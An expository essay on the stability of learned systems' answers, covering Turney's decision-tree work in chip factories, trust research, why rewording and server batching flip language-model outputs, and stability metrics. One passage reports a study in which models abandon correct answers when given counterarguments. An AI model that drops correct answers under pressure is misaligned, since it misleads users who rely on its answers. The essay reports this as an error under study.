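# Why people distrust learned systems whose answers change with small rewordings, and what output stability shows about reliability

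## Peter Turney's argument that users need stable answers

A learned system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Its stability is the degree to which its answers stay the same under changes that should not matter, such as a fresh sample of training data, a reworded question or a second run on the same input. The usual test measures accuracy, the share of questions the system answers correctly. Peter Turney, a researcher at the National Research Council of Canada, argued in the 1990s that stability should be measured too, because people find it hard to trust a system whose answers change when nothing of substance has changed, as he had seen in factories.

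### The factory case

Semiconductor plants make computer chips on wafers, which are disks of silicon. The yield is the percentage of chips or wafers that pass inspection, and when it drops, process engineers search their records for the cause. Turney's *Data Engineering for the Analysis of Semiconductor Manufacturing Data* describes batches of 20 to 30 wafers that may hold 30,000 chips in total, with several hundred recorded features that could be related to a fault, such as the oven temperature, the machine, the operator, and the supplier of the silicon.

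Turney and his colleagues searched such records with a learning algorithm, a procedure that derives a general rule from examples, called its training data. Each example was typically a past batch, with its measurements and a label for whether the yield had fallen below some threshold, such as 90 percent. The rule was a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the measurements with an answer at the end of each branch. One branch might show that the plant will reject any wafer that went through machine number 3, and an engineer who reads that knows which machine to inspect. Turney ruled out neural networks because the engineers had to be able to understand the result. The aim was to explain past failures more than to predict future ones.

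Turney reports in *Technical Note: Bias and the Quantification of Stability* (1995) that different batches of data from the same process could produce radically different trees. This disturbed the engineers, who often had good reasons to believe that the causes of low yield were fairly constant. They lost confidence in the trees, even when Turney's team could show that the trees predicted well.

Treating a statistical tool this way fits the job the engineers had to do. Suppose one month's tree points to machine 3 as the cause of bad batches, and the next month's tree points to a certain supplier. Both trees might separate good batches from bad ones quite well if most of that supplier's silicon goes through that machine. But the engineer has to decide whether to repair the machine or drop the supplier, and high predictive accuracy doesn't help with that choice.

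### The oracle passage

In the note's closing discussion, Turney turns from his engineers to users in general. He writes that stability matters especially to people who do not understand how an algorithm works. Rules that are easy to read do not change this, because the user still treats the algorithm as an oracle, here meaning a source whose answers the user receives but cannot check how it reached. Any oracle is hard to trust, and it is harder still to trust one whose answer is radically different after every "slight change to the wording of your question".

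The passage is only a few sentences long and leaves some of its reasoning unstated. Written out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. The user cannot see how the system arrived at its output. (Turney's own claim, in paraphrase.)
2. The user's trust must therefore rest on what the system says over time. (Reconstruction. Turney never states it, but without it nothing connects the oracle to consistency.)
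3. Conflicting answers to near-identical questions take that basis away. (Partly Turney's. He says that such an oracle is especially hard to trust; the reason is reconstruction.)
4. Readable output does not give the basis back. (Turney's own claim, about rules that are easy to understand.)

Users of this kind will therefore trust a system only if its answers are stable. Turney puts it more mildly, calling stability a desirable property, and he adds elsewhere in the note that it is not always desirable.

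An engineer can read every branch of a decision tree but cannot see why the algorithm produced that tree rather than another that fits the records about as well. Getting a second, different tree makes this gap obvious. The fourth premise looks odd at first because a decision tree is among the learned systems least like an oracle, but on this reading it fits with the first premise, although Turney does not say so explicitly.

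The argument depends most on its second premise, which has the least support. People can have other grounds for trust, such as a test record, an expert's endorsement or their own check of the answer. The engineers lost confidence in the trees despite the test record, but they also knew the process and could tell something was wrong by comparing the trees with what they already believed. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject has no such beliefs to compare an answer with, so the argument probably applies better to that person than to the engineers who inspired it.

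### From batches of data to typed questions

Turney used "wording" as a metaphor for a batch of data. His engineers' standing question was what causes low yield in this process. Each batch was, in effect, one way of asking it, so a slight change of wording meant another sample from the same process.

A language model is a learned system trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and a chatbot is a language model that people use by typing messages to it. The metaphor is literally true of chatbots, because the user chooses the words of a question and can ask it again in slightly different ones.

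In the factory, the algorithm ran again on new data and built a new tree, whereas a chatbot's user normally rewords a question to the same trained model. A system could be stable when its training data changes but unstable when the question is reworded, or the reverse, so Turney's experience with trees is no evidence about how often chatbots change their answers. In both cases, though, the user gets an answer and has to decide what to make of it.

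In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied recorded conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, including 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Of the answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. As recorded, most answers gave the user nothing to inspect. Yet 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer, which suggests that users do not simply accept whatever they read.

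These figures are weaker evidence against the first premise than they might seem. A user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system again, and the records do not show which users checked elsewhere. In addition, a language model assigned the labels, and one person audited a sample of them.

### The evidence behind the argument

Turney supports his argument with workplace experience rather than a user study. He does not say how many engineers lost confidence, how he could tell, or whether a more stable algorithm would have kept their trust. The note's technical contribution is a formula for stability based on how often two learned rules give the same answer.

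Turney calls monitoring the central motivation for stable algorithms, ranking it above trust. Engineers who run the algorithm on each new batch of data can compare the trees, and if the algorithm is stable, a large change in the tree means that something large has changed in the factory. With an unstable algorithm, they cannot tell a change in the process from a chance fluctuation in the data. This argument doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the system. It also justifies the engineers' reaction better than the oracle passage does, because trees that change for no reason are useless for detecting changes in the factory.

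The journal *Machine Learning* received Turney's manuscript in November 1993, and the final version is dated August 1994. dblp's listing for *Machine Learning, Volume 20, 1995* places the paper in a double issue of July 1995, directly after an overview of how to evaluate and select biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning algorithm favour some rules over others. Turney posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in 2002.

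Later work on decision trees raises the same concern outside chip factories. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) gives the example of a physician whose decision tree changes notably after retraining, and predicts that this would make the physician less likely to adopt it. *Boosted decision trees* (2022), written for physicists, warns that a small change in the training sample can produce a drastically different tree, and that large variations on small samples do not inspire much confidence in the result. But the physician is hypothetical and the warning to physicists is general, so these papers add little evidence for Turney's claim about users.

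### Trust, reliance and reliability

Turney writes of "trust" and "confidence" without defining either. The standard treatment came later, from research on autopilots, industrial controllers and similar machinery. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or adopting a chatbot's answer.

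A system's reliability is how dependably it performs correctly under the conditions in which people use it. NIST, the US standards institute, follows an international standard in defining reliability similarly, as performing as required, without failure, over a given period and under given conditions. Stability is only one part of reliability, since a system that gives the same wrong answer every time is stable but unreliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) counts repeated runs of the same task under consistency, and paraphrases, meaning rewordings that ask for exactly the same information, under robustness.

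Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. Lee and See describe a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, so that it drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. In both cases, people's trust didn't match what the machine could do. A person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) put little trust in AI compared with human experts but relied on it heavily, apparently because it was easy to reach and let them stay anonymous.

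Turney reports that the factory engineers lost confidence in the trees, but he does not say whether they stopped using them. Their loss of confidence was not necessarily bad. Lee and See want designers to aim for appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do, and if the trees were poor guides to the causes of low yield, then doubting them was appropriate. Such doubt can also protect people from overreliance, which is adopting answers that are wrong. However, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which deals with health questions, notes that lower trust may simply lead people to avoid a system, without helping them judge when to rely on it.

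Lee and See also provide some of the support that Turney's second and third premises lack. They sort the grounds of trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it), and they list predictability under performance, along with reliability and ability. Predictability belongs there because trust is an expectation about what the system will do next, and past performance can only support that expectation if the system keeps behaving the same way. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses the word differently, calling a system predictable if its stated confidence is a good sign of whether it is correct.

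The experiments that Lee and See review support this. The effect of a fault on trust depended as much on its predictability as on its size, and a small fault with unpredictable results affected trust more than a large but constant error. Operators can learn to work around a constant error, and people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. Lee and See add that a mismatch between what an operator expects and what the automation does can undermine trust even when the automation performs well. Turney's engineers faced a similar mismatch when the trees changed, because they expected the causes to be constant. Learned systems may be especially prone to this problem. Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016), in *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, list predictability among the usability principles that such systems typically violate, because a system that keeps learning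 may later give a different output for the same input.

This evidence does not show that people respond to disagreement between decision trees as they do to a fault in a controller. The fault is a plain error, whereas two trees can disagree in places and both predict well. The review also gives reason to doubt the word "must" in the second premise. If trust can rest on process and purpose as well as performance, then a user who knows how a system works, or why its designers built it, still has grounds for trust when its answers vary. Lee and See advise designers to simplify their algorithms and to show intermediate results in a form that operators can follow. This advice is hard to reconcile with Turney's fourth premise, since his engineers could follow every branch of their trees and lost confidence in them anyway.

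## Why a small change in the question can change the answer

An engineer may get a different decision tree each month, and a chatbot user may get a different answer after rewording a question. Both see the output change for no good reason, but the causes differ. A user may also send exactly the same question twice and get two different answers.

| Change | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
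| New training data | The examples, and so the rule that the algorithm derives from them | The process that produced the data, the algorithm, and the case the user asks about |
| New wording | The text of the question | The trained model and the information the user wants |
| Repeated run | Random draws, and the other requests that the server is handling | The trained model and every character of the question |

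Once trained, a decision tree always gives the same answer to the same case, though retraining next month may produce a different tree. Chatbot users can encounter all three changes, because they get a differently trained model whenever a company replaces an old one.

All three changes can reverse an answer when two candidates score almost equally. The system has to output one of them, and a tiny shift in the scores can change which one it picks.

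### Near-ties in decision trees

Turney explains the mechanism with C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees. C4.5 scores every attribute, or recorded feature, such as the machine or the supplier, by how well a question about it separates the good batches from the bad. The attribute with the highest score becomes the root, the first question in the tree. The algorithm then splits the records by their answers and repeats the procedure on each group.

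Suppose that among 200 batches, a question about the machine sorts 171 correctly and a question about the supplier sorts 169, so the machine question goes at the root of the tree. Next month's 200 batches come from the same process, but by chance the supplier question now sorts 170 correctly and the machine question 168, so the supplier question goes at the root instead. C4.5 uses a more complicated score than this count, but the order can reverse in the same way. Turney points to highly correlated attributes as one source of such reversals, because C4.5 may score them about equally.

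The reversal matters because C4.5 chooses each later question using only the records that have reached that branch. One branch receives the batches that went through machine 3 if the machine is at the root, but that supplier's batches if the supplier is at the root. The two groups overlap but are not the same, so different attributes may score highest within them, and the same can happen at every level below.

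*Stability of Decision Trees and Logistic Regression* (Arsov, Pavlovski and Kocarev, 2019) derives an upper limit on the chance that removing a single training example changes whether a decision tree answers a random case correctly. The limit is 1/v, where v is the number of leaves (the end points of the branches), or 2 percent for a tree with 50 leaves. But the proof counts only the leaf that held the removed example, and in effect leaves the rest of the tree unchanged. It also assumes that the attributes are independent of one another. A near-tie between correlated attributes violates both conditions, so the limit offers little reassurance in Turney's case.

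How often the root changes depends on the data. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* grew many trees from each of several medical data sets and counted how often each attribute was at the root. For injuries to the spleen, a standard score of the patient's consciousness was at the root of every tree. For breast cancer, the most common root attribute was at the root of only 39% of the trees, and the next most common was at the root of 22%. Near-ties between attributes would produce this variation, although the counts do not show how close the scores were.

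With enough training data, a tree with a different root can be just as accurate. *Boosted decision trees* notes that trees grown from different large samples perform equally well even when their structures differ drastically. This would explain how Turney's team could honestly tell the engineers that the trees predicted well, even though the trees kept changing.

### Near-ties in language models

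A language model puts every question through the same calculation, which *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) sets out step by step. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then recalculates these lists, taking the preceding text into account. From the final list, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software selects one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation to get the next.

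Suppose a user asks, "Do tomato plants survive a light frost?" and the model assigns a probability of 52% to "Yes" and 48% to "No". Software that always selects the most probable token will print "Yes". The user then asks, "Does a tomato plant survive a light frost?" and the probability of "Yes" falls to 48%, with "No" at 52%, so the software prints "No". This shift of four percentage points reversed the answer, but a shift from 95% to 91% would not have. The user sees only the printed word and can't tell whether the probability of "Yes" fell from 52% to 48% or from 95% to 5%.

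*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the exact condition for a reversal. Let *s*(A) and *s*(B) be the scores of the leading token and its rival, and let *d*(A) and *d*(B) be the amounts by which some change shifts them. The rival overtakes the leader only if

*d*(B) − *d*(A) > *s*(A) − *s*(B).

The inequality means that the rival has to gain more on the leader than the gap between their scores. The paper is about changes in numerical precision, but the inequality is simple algebra and applies equally to changes in wording. A lead of 52 to 48 is a gap of ln(52/48), or about 0.08, while a lead of 95 to 5 is a gap of about 2.94, which is 37 times as large. If rewording shifts scores by similar amounts on all questions, the answer should change mostly on questions where the top two answers were already close.

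Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found this pattern in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They removed apostrophes or accents from French multiple-choice questions, or added typing errors. They sorted the questions each model had originally answered correctly into four groups by the gap in probability between its top two answers. In all six models, the group with the smallest gaps had the highest share of answers that became wrong. One question required dividing 30,000 by 10 twice. A model still chose 300 when a few accents were missing, though with a different probability, but chose a wrong answer when more were missing. Spelling errors are useful for this test because they rarely give a model reason to interpret the question differently.

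The near-tie explains why a small shift can matter, but not why a harmless rewording shifts the scores. One reason may be that the model converts two versions of a question into different numbers internally. Liu and Chu checked this by measuring the distance between the internal lists of numbers for pairs of prompts with the same meaning. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the distance grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. They contrast this with an image classifier, whose early and middle layers brought the lists for pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

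They give an approximate upper limit on the change in a token's log probability, which is the distance between the two internal lists multiplied by the model's sensitivity to small changes in them. A high limit allows a large change but does not prove that one occurs. Their better evidence is an experiment in which forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer consistently reduced the effect of wording. The main tests varied the template around a question, not the question itself. The models were also small, with at most 4 billion parameters, so the explanation may not fully apply to the largest current models.

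Familiar phrasing seems to matter too. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a model that missed the correct answer when it was worded "charge of -3" but picked it when it was worded "negative three charge". Other answers went from right to wrong after a rewording because the original phrasing had helped the model. The net effect of rewording depended on how well the original phrasing matched the model's training text.

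### How one token changes the rest of an answer

A model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already selected, so an early token can affect everything after it. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) calls a token with a large effect a forking token. Its example is the question of who the current British head of state is. If the model first writes that the year is 2021, the natural conclusion is Elizabeth II, and if it writes 2024, Charles III.

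The token where two answers diverge may look unimportant. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small model and a version adjusted to reduce its preference for common tokens both began solving a school maths problem with "There are 4 friends". The original model continued with a comma and then left the birthday host out of its count. The adjusted version continued with "invited", included the host and got the right answer. The original model had already ranked the better continuation second or third. The paper presents this and two similar cases as illustrations and does not test whether the single token caused the error.

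### Why identical prompts get different answers

The simplest reason is that chatbots usually choose each token deliberately at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, a method called sampling. If "Yes" has a probability of 52% and "No" 48%, two people who send the same question will get different first words about half the time. At 95% and 5%, the first words will differ about a tenth of the time. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at temperature zero the software always selects the most probable token.

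Answers to the same question often differ even at temperature zero, which in theory should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, if a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

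A server processes many users' requests together in batches because this is faster. The batch size affects how the processor divides up long sums, which changes the order of the additions. One user's scores can therefore change slightly depending on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got identical results every time. It therefore rejects the common explanation that the changes in this case come from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order.

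The company also asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. Both birthplaces are correct, so two runs can differ in wording without differing in substance.

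These rounding differences change the model's choice where its top two scores are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small model's top token at 32,640 points in a text, first with the text run alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 points, all among the 4.3% with the smallest gaps between the top two scores. Running the text alone a second time changed nothing, which rules out ordinary variation between runs as the cause.

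*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the most probable word changing between runs. On one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The six-point lead on the first run corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.125, which rounding alone can close at the low numerical precision that many services use.

Such reversals are rare at any one token but add up over an answer. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave 256 maths questions to a small model, batching changed the top token at only 197 of roughly 30,000 steps. Those changes made 53.8% of the answers differ somewhere, although the answers averaged 119 tokens. *Exact on Paper* (2026) tested whether the graded answer changed, not just the text, and found that answer length predicted such changes almost as well as the size of the gaps did. A longer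 answer has more places where a near-tie can occur.

Small differences are therefore especially likely to affect models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one such model, with 7 billion parameters, under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, always selecting the most likely token. On a set of maths problems, the text diverged between setups for more than 90% of the questions at low numerical precision, but for 2.2% at high precision. On a harder test, the model's accuracy varied between setups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. That test has only 30 problems, so each one counts for 3.3 points.

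A model can answer differently when a question is reworded, even if repeated runs of the same wording give identical results. If rewording shifts the model's probabilities for two answers from 52/48 to 48/52, it will also do so on a perfectly repeatable server. Repeatability does make the cause easier to identify, because without it researchers can't be sure whether a different answer came from the new wording or from variation between runs.

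### Examples inside the prompt

The wording of a prompt can include data. A user who wants a chatbot to sort customer messages into complaints and enquiries can put six sorted messages in the prompt, followed by a new one. The six messages work like a small training set because they show the model which rule to apply, but they do not change the model, and their effect ends with the conversation.

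If the user replaces two of the six examples, only the wording of the prompt changes. But the examples are now also a new sample of data from the same source, like the engineers' next batch of records, and the model may sort a borderline message differently as a result. The comparison with C4.5 has limits, because a language model has already learned a good deal about complaints and may use the examples mainly to identify the task, whereas C4.5 starts with only its data.

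### When two wordings ask the same question

An answer that changes with the wording is a fault only if the question has stayed the same. A strict test is whether both wordings would have the same correct answers, whatever the facts were. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "In which city does Australia's parliament sit?" fail this test. The answer to both is Canberra, but a country can put its parliament outside its capital.

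"At how many degrees Celsius does water boil at sea level?" and "What is the boiling point of water at sea level, in Celsius?" ask the same thing, so a system should answer them alike. "Is aspirin safe for adults?" and "Is aspirin completely safe for adults?" differ by only one word but need not get the same answer. A fair reply to the first is that aspirin is safe for most adults at normal doses, while a fair reply to the second is no, because it can cause bleeding. A system that answered "yes" to both would be stable but wrong about the second question.

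Less visible changes to a question's emphasis or presuppositions (what it takes for granted) can also justify a different answer. "Why did the plant replace the *pump* in March?" is about why it replaced the pump and not some other part, while "Why did the plant replace the pump in *March*?" is about the timing. Someone who asks "When did the factory stop polluting the river?" presupposes that it did pollute the river and has stopped, so a good answer may have to correct that first.

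Hints about the asker's view are harder to judge. Someone who writes "I've read that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Does it?" may need an explanation that someone who only asks the question does not. But the hint gives the system no reason to change its answer about whether the claim is true.

A counterargument goes further than a hint because it adds content that may justify reconsidering. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented models with arguments against their correct answers. The most stable model abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, and the least stable abandoned 97.3%. These changes were errors, but they show how models respond to pressure and provide little evidence of how they respond to rewording.

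Researchers who test the effect of wording therefore have to check that their paraphrases keep the meaning of the original question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a language model to write new versions of each question and discarded those that shared too many words with the original. They then used the same model to check whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a second model to check that the original and the new version implied each other. People also judged about 1,250 pairs, with agreement of 92% to 98% depending on the data set.

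This procedure is careful, but a few doubtful pairs in every hundred still matter when the effect under study is only a few percent. Faghih and colleagues consider their paraphrases a conservative test because real users vary their wording more freely. But real users also change the meaning more often when they reword, so some of the extra variation in the answers they get would be justified.

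## How stability is measured

Turney measured stability by comparing the answers that two learned rules give to the same inputs. Researchers who study rewording compare the answers that one trained model gives to several wordings of the same question. Both scores depend heavily on which inputs the researchers choose and which answers they count as the same.

### Turney's formula

For Turney, an input is a list of attribute values for a batch of wafers. A learned rule assigns every possible input to a class, such as "normal yield" or "low yield". Take two rules, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and draw an input *a* at random. The agreement of the rules is the probability that they assign it to the same class:

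agree(*f*₁, *f*₂) = P(*f*₁(*a*) = *f*₂(*a*)).

Turney took this definition from unpublished work by Cullen Schaffer and used it to define the stability of a learning algorithm *L*. Suppose *L* derives *f*₁ from one training set and *f*₂ from another of the same size, which comes independently from the same process. The stability of *L* is the expected agreement of the two rules, meaning the average over all such pairs of training sets:

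stable(*L*) = E[agree(*f*₁, *f*₂)].

A score of 1 means that a fresh training set makes no difference to the answers. With two classes, the lowest possible score is 0.5, which an algorithm would get by tossing a coin for every batch. If a share *p* of training sets leads *L* to predict low yield for a batch, then two independent training sets give the same prediction for it with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below 0.5.

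Neither formula uses the correct class, so engineers can measure agreement on inputs whose outcome nobody knows. But an algorithm that ignores its data and always answers "normal yield" also gets a perfect stability score of 1. In a plant where 95% of batches are normal, it would be 95% accurate too, without ever identifying a bad batch. Turney acknowledges that a constant output trivially maximises stability, and he recommends measuring stability together with accuracy.

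### The procedure and its margin of error

A factory has only one set of records, so Turney gets his pairs of training sets by splitting it:

1. Split the records at random into two halves.
2. Run the algorithm on each half to get two rules.
3. Measure each rule's accuracy on the other half.
4. Generate *n* random inputs and record the share that both rules put in the same class.
5. Repeat all this *m* times with new random splits, and average the results.

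Each comparison in step 4 has two possible outcomes, same or different. If the true agreement of two rules is *p* and we compare them on *n* generated inputs, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is largest when *p* is 0.5, so it can't exceed 0.5/√*n*. With 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.005, or half a percentage point. The limit doesn't depend on the number of attributes, so 10,000 inputs are enough even for thirty yes-or-no attributes, which allow about a billion different inputs.

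The standard deviation of the final stability score is at most 0.5/√*m*, where *m* is the number of splits. With 100 splits, it can be as high as 0.05, no matter how many inputs the engineers generate. Generating more inputs takes little computation, but each new split requires training the algorithm twice more, so Turney lets the user decide how many of each to use.

This second limit accounts only for chance differences between splits. All the splits come from the same records, so if those records are unusual, further splitting won't reveal it. The procedure also trains each rule on only half the data. Turney notes that larger samples make an algorithm more stable, so his estimate probably understates how stable the algorithm would be if trained on all the records.

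### Two attributes that always coincide

Turney generates inputs because recorded batches may not show the difference between two rules. Suppose attribute *a*₁ is "went through machine 3", attribute *a*₂ is "came from supplier X", and every recorded batch has both or neither. (Turney's own example requires only a high correlation.) One rule predicts low yield from *a*₁ and the other from *a*₂.

| *a*₁ | *a*₂ | Rule using *a*₁ | Rule using *a*₂ | In the records? |
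|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Low | Low | Yes |
| No | No | Normal | Normal | Yes |
| Yes | No | Low | Normal | No |
| No | Yes | Normal | Low | No |

On the recorded batches, the two rules always agree and are equally accurate. Under a uniform draw, all four rows are equally likely, and the rules agree only half the time. Suppose the algorithm is equally likely to use either attribute. Two training sets will then give the same rule half the time, with an agreement of 1, and different rules half the time, with an agreement of 0.5. The algorithm's stability under the uniform draw is the average of these, 0.75.

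Turney explains the idea with an old story about a philosopher who defined a person as a featherless biped. A pupil plucked a chicken and presented it as a person. The definition had fitted everything the philosopher had seen, but the chicken showed that it didn't mean the same thing as "person". Turney also considered generating inputs with every correlation reversed, but this is generally impossible. Suppose two attributes are both the exact opposite of a third, and therefore match each other. Reversing every correlation would require both to match the third while being opposites of each other, which is a contradiction.

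Such inputs may never occur, but disagreement about them still matters if the engineers want to know what to fix, as Turney's did. If all of supplier X's silicon goes through machine 3 and nothing else does, no real batch matches the last two rows of the table. A disagreement about those rows then never produces a wrong prediction, and engineers who only want to predict which batches will fail can ignore it. But if they send supplier X's silicon to another machine, the last row becomes a real batch, and the two rules make opposite predictions about it.

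This reply does not address another weakness of uniform inputs. For a measurement such as temperature, someone has to choose the range, and the score depends on that choice. Suppose one rule predicts low yield above 900 degrees and another above 905. They agree on 99.75% of inputs if the range is 0 to 2,000 degrees, but on only 75% if it is 890 to 910.

Arsov and colleagues describe a later framework that uses real examples instead. Researchers draw two new training sets from the original one, then compare the resulting rules either on all the original examples or on those missing from the new sets. This shows how often a change of training data would affect real cases, but it would rate the two rules in the table as agreeing perfectly.

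The score also depends on the process that produced the data. Philipp, Rusch and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Stability of Results from Supervised Statistical Learning*, show that even unstable algorithms, including the family that contains decision trees, can give stable results on some kinds of data. C4.5's score on one factory's data may therefore not hold for other data.

### Why Turney compares answers and not the text of the rules

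Turney rejects the easier method of comparing the trees directly, such as by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. Every format would need its own measure, so nobody could compare a decision tree with a neural network. Comparing text would also treat equivalent rules as different. For example, one tree might test for machine 3 and then for a temperature above 900 degrees, while another runs the same tests in the opposite order. If both predict low yield only when both conditions are true, they behave identically. Turney proves that for rules built from yes-or-no attributes, agreement is 1 if and only if the rules are logically equivalent, provided that every input has some chance of appearing.

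Measuring agreement on generated inputs suits monitoring a factory better than it suits his argument about trust, because an engineer reads the tree itself, not its answers to 10,000 generated inputs. Two trees could have an agreement of 1 but start with different questions, and an engineer comparing them could still think the system had changed its conclusions.

### Measures for reworded questions

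Tests of rewording use one trained model and vary the wording instead of the training set. Faghih and colleagues give a model the original question and its paraphrases, label each answer, usually as correct or incorrect, and calculate several measures from the labels. The invented example below has four questions, each in five wordings.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 |
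|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in the original wording | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Average accuracy | Share of correct answers across all questions and wordings | 10 of 20, 50% |
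| Majority accuracy | Share of questions for which "correct" is the most common label | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Strict accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in every wording | 1 of 4, 25% |
| At-least-one accuracy | Share of questions answered correctly in one wording or more | 4 of 4, 100% |
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original label differs from the majority label | 2 of 4, 50% |
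| Any disagreement | Share of questions with at least two different labels | 3 of 4, 75% |

Every column of the first table contains two correct answers, so accuracy is 50% whichever wording a tester uses. But the model answers only question 1 consistently. Its answers to question 2 go from right to mostly wrong, while its answers to question 3 go from wrong to mostly right, so the changes cancel out. A tester who compared only the totals would wrongly conclude that wording makes no difference.

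The mismatch rate misses question 4, where one lucky paraphrase does not change the majority. The any-disagreement measure counts that question, but it treats one odd answer out of five the same as a three-to-two split. The closest equivalent of Turney's stability is the chance that two different wordings of a question, picked at random, get the same label. In the example this is 65%, so the two wordings disagree 35% of the time. Faghih and colleagues use a formula that allows the same wording to be picked twice, which lowers the disagreement to 28%.

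Measured stability depends on how answers are labelled as much as on the formula. Suppose a model answers a maths problem with 12 in one wording and 15 in another, and the correct answer is 14. The model is perfectly stable on this question if the labels are "correct" and "wrong", but unstable if each number is its own label. Faghih and colleagues calculated several measures both ways for maths problems and found variation in the numerical answers that did not show up with the simpler labels. A user who tries both wordings sees 12 and then 15, so labelling each number separately better reflects how consistent the model looks to users.

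### Agreement by chance

A model can often give the same answer to two wordings of a question because it is usually right. If its accuracies on the two wordings are *p* and *q* and its errors are unrelated, it will be right on both or wrong on both with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), which compares image classifiers with people, gives the example of two answerers, each 95% accurate with unrelated errors, that agree on 90.5% of items.

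Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In the example with four questions, each wording has an accuracy of 50%, so chance agreement is 0.5. The observed agreement averages 0.65, which gives a kappa of 0.15/0.5, or 0.3. In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) applied kappa to the answers themselves, comparing a model's predictions before and after a change in its instructions or examples.

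Correcting for chance agreement can lower the score substantially. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) reports two automatic classifiers that gave the same label to 82.3% of 3,232 items but had a kappa of only 0.35. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 73% agreement.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is undefined when both answerers are always right, because the formula then divides by zero. Kappa is also undefined for the algorithm that always answers "normal yield", so that algorithm at least doesn't get a perfect score. When the two accuracies differ, kappa's maximum is also low. If one wording is 95% accurate and another 75%, they can agree on at most 80% of questions, and kappa cannot exceed 0.27.

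Kappa helps show whether two wordings fail on the same questions, but it is a poor measure of what a user experiences. If two wordings are each 95% accurate and their errors are unrelated, their kappa is 0, yet someone who tries both will get one right and one wrong answer less than a tenth of the time.

### When two written answers are the same

Answers are easy to compare when they are letters or numbers. With free text, a program that requires an exact match will count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different, which can make a model look unstable when only its phrasing has changed. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flaw or Artifact?* with 12 versions of the instructions around each question. On a set of science questions, one model's accuracy varied between versions with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points when a program scored the probabilities of the answer options,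 and 0.5 points when a language model graded the written answers.

The result shows that some reported instability came from the grading, but not that individual answers were stable. Answers can change while the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings is zero, as in the four-question example. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 300 questions, 50 from each of six data sets. For 73% of the questions, the grade was the same under all 12 versions. Fleiss' kappa, which extends the chance correction to more than two sets of answers, was 0.81 on the same data. The same answers can therefore look very stable or only fairly stable, depending on the measure.

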